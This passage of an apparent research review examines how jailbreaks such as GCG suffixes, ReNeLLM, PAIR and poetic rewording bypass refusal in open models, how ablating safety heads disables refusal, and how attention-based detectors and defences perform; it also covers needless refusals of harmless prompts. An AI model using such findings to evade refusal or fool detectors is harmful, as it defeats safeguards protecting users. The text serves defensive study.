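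The researchers next compared each suffix's average dominance with the share of requests on which it worked, using 350 suffixes of varying universality. The rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which is moderate and leaves about 70% of the variance in the suffixes' ranking unexplained. They picked the layer using 10 requests and found similar values on the 20 others. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation at layer 21 was 0.62, with a wider interval (0.46 to 0.74) because there were only 100 suffixes.

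It also describes suffixes, which is different from predicting whether one attempt will succeed. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attempts that the model had refused, the more universal suffixes still had higher dominance. Those attempts all had the same outcome, so the outcome can't explain the differences in dominance. A suffix that works on half of all requests may also score highly on the half where it fails.

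This is a serious problem for predicting refusal, but less of one for a detector that only has to flag GCG suffixes, since a failed attack is still worth flagging. A deployed detector would also have to locate the suffix.

### Suppressing the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence avoids this last difficulty. It ranks all contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and scales the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. It needs no retraining and handles benign and harmful prompts the same way.

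The researchers tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts per model. Attack success starts at 60% in all three models because they built the test set from 60% successful prompts, 20% failed ones and 20% borderline ones. To measure any loss in performance, they used the same kind of win rate on benign instructions as Hu and colleagues, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success | Win rate on benign instructions | MMLU accuracy |
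|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The defence lowers win rate by 1.0 to 2.2 points and MMLU by at most one point. These losses are small compared with the fall in attack success. However, all the suffixes came from attacks on undefended models, so an attacker who optimised against the defended model might do better.

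The result also helps answer the question that the blocking experiment left open. The defence shrinks contributions after the softmax, so the attention it removes doesn't pass to the harmful request in the same layer. Attention weights in later layers can still change as a result, but the model can evidently return to refusing without that direct boost. The defence selects contributions by attention weight alone, so the weights must contain enough information to find many of the contributions the attack depends on.

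These experiments cover only one family of attacks, GCG suffixes, which are short strings of near-gibberish at the end of a prompt. A jailbreak that spreads a harmful request through a long story may not depend on any comparable attention path.

### Safety heads

Other researchers have started from the refusal and looked for the heads that support it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, use a "refusal direction", which is the difference between the average hidden state on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones. They score each head by how much of its output at the last token lies along that direction:

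s = |o · r| / ‖r‖

where o is the head output and r is the refusal direction. They then remove the outputs of the highest-scoring heads (a procedure called ablation) and check whether the model still refuses. Because of the absolute value, a head that pushes strongly away from refusal scores as highly as one that pushes equally strongly towards it.

Removing a moderate number of attention heads made harmful answers much more common in a test of 50 harmful requests on four open chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused a request when intact but complied with 50 of its 1,024 heads removed. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and in Llama 2 several of them ranked among the top 50 for every request.

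Ablation also damages the model in ways unrelated to safety. With around 200 heads removed, responses became incoherent or very short. Qwen 7B began to reply that it was unsure what the user meant, in 4% of cases with 100 heads removed and 36% with 150. Simply counting harmful answers would class these replies as safe.

Huang and colleagues also compared the eight highest-scoring heads on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of them. In Llama 2, the heads' combined score was consistently lower for the jailbreaks. But the pattern varied by attack, and under one attack a particular head's score rose while the total fell. A detector that relies on a single head could therefore work on one attack and fail on another.

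These are scores of head outputs, so they can fall because a head attends to different tokens or because the tokens it attends to contain different information. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes two forms of ablation that help distinguish these causes. The first multiplies a head's query or key matrix by a very small number. This moves all the attention scores towards zero and makes the attention weights nearly equal, so each of the five tokens in the "Kill process" example would get about 0.20. The head still passes on information, but it no longer selects which tokens the information comes from. The second shrinks the value matrix, which almost removes the head's output but leaves its attention weights unchanged. If the first form alone made a model stop refusing, that would be direct evidence that refusal depends on where the head attends.

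Huang and colleagues propose switching off random heads during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on a few of them. They report that models trained this way can lose more heads before they stop refusing, and that they resist several jailbreak methods considerably better. This training might make detection harder, because a detector that uses only a handful of heads depends on refusal being concentrated in a few heads, and the training removes that concentration.

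### Recognising harm and writing refusal

Removing an attention head can stop a refusal either because the head produces the refusal itself or because it supplies information that a later part of the model depends on. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these roles apart by measuring what attention and the feed-forward network (MLP) each add to the hidden state in each layer.

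To measure recognition, they train a probe on each addition to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and report the probe's AUROC. A high AUROC means that the addition contains information about harm, whether or not the model acts on it.

For refusal, they convert a hidden state into scores for possible next tokens, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They then compare tokens typical of refusals with tokens typical of compliance:

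refusal evidence = ln(Σ exp(z_r)) − ln(Σ exp(z_c))

where z_r and z_c are the scores of the refusal and compliance tokens. If the refusal tokens are together eight times as probable as the compliance tokens, the evidence is ln 8, or 2.08. The refusal-writing score of a component is the change in this value when the component adds its output. If the evidence is −0.50 before a feed-forward network acts and 2.08 afterwards, that network gets a score of 2.58. To find out whether a component responds to harm specifically, Weng and colleagues subtract its average score on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones.

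They applied both measures to 18 pairs of open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In all 36 models, harm was easier to detect in what attention added than in what the feed-forward networks added, especially in early layers. In all 18 trained versions, the feed-forward networks added more of the refusal signal than attention did.

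Training didn't systematically improve recognition of harmful prompts, but it increased the feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal in every pair. The base models could already separate harmful from harmless prompts internally, and their main weakness was in turning that information into a refusal.

Some details depend on the set-up. In the main comparison, the last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive feed-forward writing before training and 64% after it. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models the same plain text, the total still rose in all six, but the late share rose in only two. They also tried three alternatives to their list of refusal and compliance tokens. Across three models and all four lists, the feed-forward networks wrote more refusal than attention did in 11 of 12 cases.

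In six Qwen models, probes could detect harm at every point sampled during the reasoning, though less well in the middle than near the answer. Refusal writing stayed low throughout the reasoning, then jumped just before the first word of the answer. These models therefore kept the information that a request was harmful, even though long reasoning may dilute attention to the request.

### Testing the link between the two

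A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Weng and colleagues also intervened on the model. They matched harmful prompts with benign ones and copied the attention outputs of a chosen group of layers from one prompt to the other. They then repeated the copy but reset selected feed-forward outputs, mostly in later layers, to their original values. If attention affects refusal through the feed-forward networks, the reset should cancel much of the copy's effect.

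The table shows the outcomes for 100 pairs with reasoning switched off. The first three columns of figures show the number of refusals of benign prompts that received attention outputs from harmful ones. The last three show the number of times harmful prompts got compliance after receiving attention outputs from benign ones.

| Model | Benign refused, original | After copying | After copying and reset | Harmful answered, original | After copying | After copying and reset |
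|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Gemma 4 behaves almost exactly as the account predicts. Copying attention outputs from harmful prompts raised its refusals of benign prompts from 14 to 58, and the reset brought them back to 16. The copying changed almost nothing in Qwen3.5-9B, so the account fits some models much better than others. With reasoning switched on, the effects on actual responses were small.

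As a control, the researchers reset the later attention outputs instead of the feed-forward outputs, at the same layers and on prompts they hadn't used to choose those layers. Resetting the feed-forward outputs removed 27% to 83% of the change in refusal evidence in three models. Resetting the attention outputs removed 19% in one model and increased the change in the other two.

The choice of feed-forward layers mattered less in some models than in others. In Gemma 4, resetting a random set of later layers removed 74% of the effect in one direction and 84% in the other, compared with 82% and 87% for the selected layers. The difference was much larger in Qwen3-8B, where resetting random layers removed about 30% of the effect and resetting the selected layers removed 65% to 69%.

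These experiments copy head outputs, as the Gemma 2 transplants did. "Attention sees" in the title refers to the information that heads deliver, and the experiments don't test whether that information is visible in the attention weights.

### Jailbreaks and needless refusals on the two scores

Weng and colleagues turn the measures into two scores for each prompt, both available before the first response token. The perception score averages the outputs of the harm probes over selected attention layers, after putting the layers on a common scale. The decision score averages the refusal writing of selected feed-forward networks. They compared groups of prompts on three models:

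| Prompts | Perception score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests that the model answers | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful requests that it refuses | High | High |
| ReNeLLM jailbreaks | Lowest of the four attacks | Fairly low |
| PAIR and AutoDAN jailbreaks | Higher than ReNeLLM | Low |
| Harmless requests that it refuses | Higher than similar requests that it answers | Higher than similar requests that it answers |

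ReNeLLM, which had the highest success rate, seems to prevent the model from recognising the harm. Using a different measure, Pu and colleagues similarly found that the model paid less attention to sensitive words under ReNeLLM than under PAIR. With PAIR and AutoDAN, the model retains more of the information about harm but still rarely refuses. A detector that looks only for weak recognition of harm would therefore work better against ReNeLLM than against the other two.

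GCG prompts had decision scores close to those of plain harmful requests, and they succeeded less often. These scores are group averages, so if most GCG prompts fail, the average mainly reflects the failures. The result therefore may not conflict with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that GCG suffixes suppress the request.

Needless refusals show a different pattern from jailbreaks. Harmless requests from XSTest, a set of safe questions that can sound dangerous, scored higher on both measures when the model refused them than when it answered. Their perception scores were still lower than those of plainly harmful requests, so a model may refuse a harmless question even when it detects less harm in it than in a harmful one.

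To test the scores on individual prompts, Weng and colleagues trained a classifier on the layer-by-layer values behind those scores. They used its predictions of whether a request was harmful and whether the model would refuse it to decide whether to add a reminder to the prompt. The reminder could stress safety, helpfulness or both. They evaluated eight models on jailbreaks that had previously worked and harmless requests that the models had previously refused, so both error rates start high. They also included ordinary requests to check for new refusals.

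| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests still refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 30.5% | 85.2% | 2.9% |
| Reminder chosen by perception values | 39.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Reminder chosen by decision values | 37.2% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Reminder chosen by both | 35.2% | 55.7% | 0.1% |

The decision values, which come from the feed-forward networks, did better than the attention-based perception values on both jailbreaks and needless refusals. Using both sets of values improved the results further, especially on harmless requests. Adding a safety reminder to every prompt stopped slightly more jailbreaks but left most needless refusals in place.

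## Predicting the outcome when harmful intent is held constant

Blocking or transplanting attention shows whether a jailbreak depends on it. A detector must instead predict from the attention weights whether a particular attempt will work. Prompts that work often differ in wording from prompts that fail, so a detector may be picking up only the wording. Sorokoletova and colleagues therefore gave Qwen3-14B the same harmful requests as prose and as poetry, and recorded the attention from the response back to the prompt. Earlier research on hallucination used a similar approach.

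### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied cases where a model has the correct facts in its prompt and still writes something that they don't support. They suspected that the model then attends less to the prompt, which they call the context, and more to its own earlier words. For each head, they calculate a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

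A(context) is the average weight per context token, and A(new) is the average weight per token generated so far, so the ratio differs from the total share of attention on the context. If a head puts 0.80 of its attention on a 100-token context and 0.20 on 20 generated tokens, the averages are 0.008 and 0.010. The ratio is then 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.010), or about 0.44, even though the context gets most of the attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5 whatever the lengths, whereas its raw averages shrink as the text gets longer.

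Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so every generated token yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a span of text and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate factual spans from hallucinated ones. The spans came from 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinations. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on hidden states. These are the AUROCs after training on question answering:

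| Text scored | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans marked in advance | Question answering | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Spans marked in advance | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Eight-token windows | Question answering | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |

The ratios' performance drops less than that of hidden states when the task changes, although hidden states did slightly better on marked spans when the researchers trained on summaries and tested on questions. Neither signal is strong in the last row, which is closest to real use because nobody marks the spans of a new response in advance.

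The useful information was spread over many heads. Using only the ten heads with the largest coefficients lowered the AUROC on summaries from 0.853 to 0.712, while using 100 heads gave 0.828. More attention to the context predicted a factual answer in some heads and a hallucination in others, and a mixture of both kinds did better than either kind alone. Averaging all the heads would partly cancel these opposite signals.

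However, a classifier that uses individual heads does not transfer directly to another model. Chuang and colleagues had to fit a map between the heads of Llama 2 7B and 13B before they could use the smaller model's classifier on the larger one. On spans marked in advance, its AUROC was still 0.06 to 0.13 lower than that of a classifier trained on the larger model. On eight-token windows the gap was less than 0.02, but both classifiers scored only about 0.6. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) used lookback ratios from six models from different families, training on five and testing on the sixth without such a map. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to chance. They also compared heads in the same position in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. On one hallucinated token, the ratios had a correlation of only 0.04.

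### The same requests as prose and poetry

Sorokoletova and colleagues took 1,197 prose prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote them as poems, producing 1,200 poetry prompts. Qwen3-14B answered all of them with its thinking mode switched off, always choosing the most probable next token, so there is one response per prompt.

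Three open models judged whether each response was unsafe, and people checked the verdicts. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, graded answers to poems it had written itself, but the human check makes this less worrying.

| Format | Safe responses | Unsafe responses | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1,072 | 125 | 10.4% |
| Poetry | 637 | 563 | 46.9% |

Because both formats contain the same requests, a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

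The classifiers used the 72 features described earlier, one for each combination of three response phases, four layer groups and six groups of prompt tokens. The token groups are harmful content, figurative language, technical vocabulary, function words (such as articles and prepositions), punctuation, and the remaining scene-setting text. A token can belong to more than one group. One feature is the average attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 during the first 17 generation steps.

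Sorokoletova and colleagues used a separate set of 20 prose–poetry pairs to group the layers by how closely their attention profiles correlated. They used the same pairs to adjust the instructions for the three language models that marked harmful, figurative and technical words, until the marking agreed fully with human annotations.

They trained one classifier on all the prompts to predict the format, and two more, one for prose and one for poetry, to predict whether the response would be safe. The main classifier was again a logistic regression, with a penalty that removes features of little use. They divided the data into five folds and tested on each fold after training on the other four. For the format classifier, they kept both versions of a request in the same fold so that it was never tested on a request it had trained on in the other format.

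Because 89.6% of the prose responses were safe, a classifier could reach that accuracy on the full set by calling every response safe. The researchers therefore drew balanced samples of 122 safe and 122 unsafe responses, repeated the draw five times, and averaged over the 25 resulting tests. The poetry data were balanced enough that the researchers kept all 1,200 prompts and only weighted errors on the rarer class more heavily.

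### Format is easy to predict and the outcome is not

| Prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry or prose | 98.5% | 50.1% | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe, prose | 67.3% | 50.0% | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe, poetry | 65.8% | 53.1% | 0.722 |

The classifier for format used 39 of the 72 features and was almost always right. The classifier for the outcome of poems was right for about 790 of 1,200. That is better than always guessing "safe", which would be right for 637, but it still misclassified about a third of the poems.

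The prose result is less certain because accuracy varied more between folds, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points against 3.5 for poetry, and each prose fold contained only about 49 test prompts. A support vector machine reached 60% on prose and 65% on poetry, and a small neural network reached 64% and 67%. These classifiers are more flexible and would probably have found part of a strong but complicated pattern if the 72 features had contained one.

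Even the modest prose result would look worse at the natural rate of unsafe responses. If the classifier were right 67.3% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses, it would catch 84 of the 125 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 351 of the 1,072 safe ones, for a precision of 19%.

Attention to the harmful content contributed most to predicting the outcome for both poems and prose. This fits the earlier work by Pu, Hu and their colleagues, which focused on the words that express the request. Other features predicted opposite outcomes in the two formats. For example, more attention to technical vocabulary predicted a safe response to a poem but an unsafe response to prose. A classifier trained only on prose might therefore make systematic errors on poems, though Sorokoletova and colleagues did not train a classifier on one format and test it on the other.

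Length is a simpler explanation for the near-perfect format result than the one they give, that the model recognises poetry. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, so each token would receive less attention simply because attention is spread over more tokens. Averaging within token groups corrects for the number of tokens in each group, but not for this effect of prompt length.

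The coefficients are also consistent with the classifier partly measuring length. The largest were for punctuation and function words, and for both, more attention per token predicted prose. The study didn't test a classifier that used only the number of tokens, which would show how much of the 98.5% length alone could explain. The weaker predictions of the outcome could also depend partly on length, if longer poems succeed more or less often than shorter ones.

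### When a style detector looks like a safety detector

If the researchers had mixed the two formats and trained one classifier to predict unsafe responses, it could have scored well without learning anything about safety. Poems account for 563 of the 688 unsafe responses, or 82%. Prose accounts for 1,072 of the 1,709 safe ones, or 63%. Consider a rule that gives every poem a high risk score and every prose prompt a low one, and compare a random unsafe case with a random safe one:

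| Unsafe case | Safe case | Share of comparisons | Result | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Prose | 51% | Correct | 0.51 |
| Same format as the safe case | Same format as the unsafe case | 42% | Tie, counts half | 0.21 |
| Prose | Poem | 7% | Wrong | 0 |

The rule's AUROC is 0.72, the same as the trained classifier's on poetry alone, but within poetry the rule's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives every poem the same score. A classifier trained on the mixed data could reproduce this rule almost perfectly, since attention identifies the format 98.5% of the time.

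The classifier could also combine the two signals. If it ranked all poems above all prose prompts and ordered the prompts within each format as accurately as the separate classifiers do, its AUROC on the mixed data would be about 0.81. Someone who saw only that figure would overestimate how well attention predicts which poems succeed.

A detector of harmful requests also needs to be trained on benign prompts, including harmless poems. Otherwise it could score well just by recognising poetry. Sorokoletova and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their results can't show whether attention patterns differ between harmful and harmless poems.

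In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this kind of failure in probes trained on hidden states. The probes separated malicious from benign prompts with over 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But they caught between 0.4% and 43% of malicious prompts from AdvBench, which they had not seen in training, depending on the model and the training data. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases came fairly close to the probes on the datasets used in training, with most results above 95%.

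Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned how malicious prompts in the training data were phrased. The same test would be useful for attention features, which also change with phrasing.

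Predictions of jailbreak success have a similar weakness when a dataset mixes several attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained hidden-state probes on attempts that used 35 attack methods against five models. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes predicted the outcome with over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two. But the methods' success rates varied greatly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 4% and the highest was 40%, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the method.

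To test this, Kirch and colleagues left one attack method out of the training data at a time and predicted its outcomes. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. The main exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features inside the model. Accuracy would also drop if the probes had partly learned to identify attacks. But the probes probably learned more than how to recognise attacks, because the models complied less often when the researchers used non-linear probes to shift the hidden states away from predicted success.

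*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) also kept the harmful intent constant while changing the style. The researchers took 2,134 harmful requests and removed the words that only specified the form of the answer. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when those words were present. For 35 of the models, the researchers measured the average attention to the style words before the response began and subtracted the average attention to the words expressing the harmful intent.

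Models with a larger attention difference tended to be more affected by style, with a rank correlation of 0.456 across models. This correlation could arise because some model families attend more to style and are also less safe, even if the attention difference never predicted which requests a given model would answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues' outcome classifiers are closer to what a detector needs because they compare individual prompts within one model and one format.

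Their comparison holds intent constant between the formats, but the poems that succeed contain different requests from the poems that fail. A classifier could therefore do better than chance by recognising subjects on which Qwen3-14B is generally less safe. Comparing successful and failed poems written for the same request would remove this possibility.

### Whether the missing signal lies outside attention

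Sorokoletova and colleagues infer from the weak predictions in both formats that the computation behind safe behaviour is not concentrated in attention, and probably involves the feed-forward networks and the residual stream. Weng and colleagues' finding that feed-forward networks write most of the refusal signal supports this. However, the classifier results only show that these 72 features predict the outcome poorly, and the attention weights could contain information that the features leave out.

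Taking the maximum over heads could easily hide a difference in attention between refusal and compliance. Suppose one head puts 0.30 of its attention on a harmful word when the model is about to refuse and 0.05 when it is about to comply. If another head in the same layer always puts 0.50 on that word, the maximum is 0.50 in both cases.

Averaging over layers removes nearly as much of the signal. Even if the maximum fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in one layer, averaging over the 33 layers of the last group would shrink the change to less than 0.008. Huang and colleagues found the heads most important for refusal mainly in the middle and upper layers. If Qwen3-14B is similar, most of its safety heads fall into this group. The researchers grouped layers whose overall attention looked alike, but those layers don't necessarily contribute equally to refusal.

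Averaging over token groups also removes detail. A head might respond to a single decisive word, but the average combines its weight on that word with its weights on every other word the judges marked as harmful. In a poem that spreads the request over several lines, attention could move from one part of the request to another without changing the average.

Some evidence comes from Bar-Shalom and colleagues' LEMON, a neural network detector that receives each head's attention weights separately. It treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them. It can combine information across heads and layers, but its output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer, so it can work on models with different arrangements of heads. The researchers tested it on harmful requests that all ended in the same GCG suffix, so it couldn't predict an attack's success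 by recognising the type of attack.

LEMON made its prediction before the first response token, using only attention within the prompt. On models it had not seen in training, its average AUROC was 0.650, ranging from 0.550 on Mistral Nemo to 0.751 on Llama 2 7B. A version that processes each head separately until the final prediction averaged 0.633. On the same prompts, average attention to the instructions over all heads and layers scored 0.585. These results suggest that the attention weights contain some information about the outcome before the response begins, and that merging the heads may lose part of it. But LEMON is a trained network and the simple average is not, so training may also explain part of the gap between them.

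The LEMON result is lower than the AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.722 that Sorokoletova and colleagues report for prose and poetry, but LEMON's test was harder. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained and tested on the same model, and their features cover 50 tokens of the response, whose text alone often shows whether the model is refusing. Given that advantage, an AUROC of about 0.72 is poor.

Their inference about attention in general also rests on a single model. They expect it to hold for other models because poetic jailbreaks work on many of them, but models can be vulnerable to the same prompts for different internal reasons. The interventions by Weng and colleagues had very different effects in different models, even within the Qwen family.

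A more direct test would be to train two classifiers on the same poems, one using the attention weights of individual heads and the other using hidden states at the same positions, and to repeat this on several models. If the hidden states predicted jailbreak success well and the individual heads did not, that would be a good reason to look for the signal outside the attention weights.

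## Classifiers trained on attention to the system prompt

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every prompt, so Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged their attention weights down to 72 features. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) avoids that averaging by placing the same safety instruction before every user prompt and recording how much attention a small model gives to each token of the instruction. Siska and Sankaran reasoned that a jailbreak makes a model disregard its instructions, so attention to the instructions should look different when a prompt contains a jailbreak.

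### From a safety instruction to 640 features

The two Microsoft researchers used Phi-2, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the newer Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion. The detector works in four steps:

1. The small model reads the safety instruction and the user's prompt, then generates a single token.
2. The detector takes the attention weights from that token to every token of the instruction. It uses only the last layer, which Siska and Sankaran expected to have the most influence on the output.
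3. It standardises the weights within each head (subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation) and joins them into one list. An instruction of 20 tokens and a layer of 32 heads give 640 numbers.
4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, labels the list as a jailbreak or benign.

The small model doesn't have to be the chatbot that the detector protects, so a developer can put the detector in front of a closed model whose attention weights outsiders can't record. But the features describe how Phi-2 reacts to a prompt, and the protected model may react differently. The labels also indicate only whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt, not whether the attempt works.

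Siska and Sankaran don't specify whether their detector standardises attention weights over the instruction tokens of a single prompt or across the training prompts. The choice matters because prompt length affects the weights. Under uniform attention, a 20-token instruction gets 63% of the attention when a 12-token question follows it and 12% when a 150-token jailbreak does. Standardising within a single prompt removes this difference. Weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and so do weights half as large. Standardising across the training prompts preserves the difference, so the random forest can use it to infer prompt length.

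They wrote three instructions against harmful content and three against attempts to override instructions, then tested 15 system prompts: each instruction alone and every pairing of one from each kind. For Phi-2, the best prompt was a single sentence telling the model to refuse commands to disregard information. Combining the longest instruction of each kind gave the lowest F1.

### Results at high precision

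| Use | Prompts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training, jailbreaks | TrustLLM benchmark, 14 categories | 1,400 |
| Training, benign | Chatbot prompts generated by GPT-4 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles | 4,500 |
| Test, known jailbreaks | Collected from forums, social media and other sites, with repetitive ones removed | 269 |
| Test, novel jailbreaks | Generated by a system of language-model agents | 577 |
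| Test, benign | Factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset | 2,000 |

The agents started from the categories of the known jailbreaks and proposed new strategies, so "novel" here means new variants more than unrelated attacks.

Siska and Sankaran required a precision above 0.99, because a product can't block many ordinary users. XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, had the highest F1 without this requirement (0.95 on known jailbreaks and 0.92 on novel ones), but only the random forest could reach that precision.

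They compared the attention features with text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a prompt's wording or meaning, and with GPT-4 acting as a detector. They report F1, but with precision fixed, recall follows from it:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

An F1 of 0.86 and a precision of 0.99 give a recall of 0.8514 / 1.12, or 0.76. The recall columns below assume a precision of exactly 0.99.

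| Detector | F1, known | F1, novel | Recall, known | Recall, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 attention | 0.86 | 0.86 | 76% | 76% |
| Phi-3.5-mini attention | 0.62 | 0.62 | 45% | 45% |
| Word-frequency features (TF-IDF) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 11% | 26% |
| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 62% | 59% |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 | 74% | 51% |
| GPT-4, pre-trained | 0.90 | 0.86 | 83% | 76% |
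| GPT-4, safety-tuned | 0.99 | 0.97 | 99% | 95% |

Phi-2 attention and ada-2 embeddings perform almost equally well on known jailbreaks, scoring 0.86 and 0.85, a difference of about four prompts out of 269. On novel jailbreaks, attention detects about 439 of 577 prompts and ada-2 about 292. Siska and Sankaran emphasise this comparison, but Sentence Transformer embeddings detect about 341 of the novel prompts, so attention's lead over the best embedding is about 98 prompts, which is still substantial.

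Some of that lead may come from how Siska and Sankaran selected the settings. They chose the best system prompt for each detector based on its results on the novel jailbreaks themselves, and they list no separate validation set for choosing thresholds. The attention detector could benefit from the best of 15 system prompts, while the embedding classifiers had no system prompt to choose. The embedding classifiers were also fairly weak text classifiers. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), the best text classifier on known jailbreaks was a BERT language model fine-tuned for the task, which Siska and Sankaran didn't try.

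Safety-tuned GPT-4 is the most accurate detector in the table. It misses about 28 of the novel jailbreaks, compared with about 138 for Phi-2 attention. The argument for using Phi-2 attention is that it takes less compute. Siska and Sankaran estimate that GPT-4 has 800 times as many parameters as Phi-2.

### When one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak

A precision of 0.99 sounds safe enough for a product, but it depends on the test set, where 22% of the prompts are novel jailbreaks. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and that the detector keeps the same recall and false-positive rate:

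| | Test set | One million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 577 | 1,000 |
| Jailbreaks caught | 439 | 760 |
| Benign prompts | 2,000 | 999,000 |
| False alarms | 4 | About 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 28% |

Only about a quarter of the alarms would be right. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second, more expensive check, but not if it suspends the user's account.

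The estimate is also rough because it depends on about four false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for 4 in 2,000 runs from 0.05% to 0.5%, so precision could be anywhere from 13% to 58%. To keep a precision of 99% at this base rate, the detector could flag only about one benign prompt in 130,000, and a test with 2,000 benign prompts is too small to show whether it does. GPT-4 has the same problem, since its higher recall doesn't reduce false alarms.

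### The choice of benign prompts

Even a false-positive rate measured on a million factual questions might not carry over to ordinary chatbot traffic. The benign test set contains only questions, and the benign training prompts all derive from encyclopaedia articles. Siska and Sankaran's example of a benign prompt is a nine-word question about an actress's age, while their example of a jailbreak is just over 100 words long. Real users also paste in contracts, set up role-playing games, and write long instructions about tone and format.

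The detector could therefore be separating short factual questions from long conversational messages, much as attention separated prose from poetry in the experiment with Qwen3-14B. Word-frequency features performed poorly, which is some evidence against this, because a difference in vocabulary alone should have helped them too. But such features usually don't record length, so the detector could still be relying on length.

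The illustrated jailbreak is a friendly message that praises someone's programming projects and asks for tips on collecting data from websites. It contains no command to ignore instructions, and an ordinary user could have written it. If many of the generated jailbreaks are like this, high recall on them partly means that the detector would flag harmless messages in the same style. Siska and Sankaran don't report how many of the generated prompts work as jailbreaks.

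Bao, Niu and colleagues (2026) used harder benign prompts in *PADD*. They matched the benign calibration prompts to the jailbreaks in length and tested on 250 safe but dangerous-sounding questions from XSTest and 150 other harmless prompts. They also labeled an attack as adversarial only if the model gave a harmful answer.

PADD also adds a safety text, but it measures how that text changes the attention within the user's prompt. It averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, with and without the added text, and computes a risk score:

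J = K / H

K is the change in how the last token distributes its attention over the prompt, measured by KL divergence (0 for identical distributions). H is the average change in attention entropy over all positions, with each entropy divided by its maximum to correct for length. Bao and colleagues expected that in jailbreaks, the added text would change the last token's attention more and the entropy across the prompt less. They used 500 labeled prompts to set a threshold for each model and did not train a classifier.

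On four open models, PADD reduced the average attack success rate from 19–45% to 0.4–3.0%. It rejected 5.2% of benign prompts on Llama 3 8B and none on the other three models. Those three results each rest on only a few hundred benign prompts, so the true false-positive rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than one in ten flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

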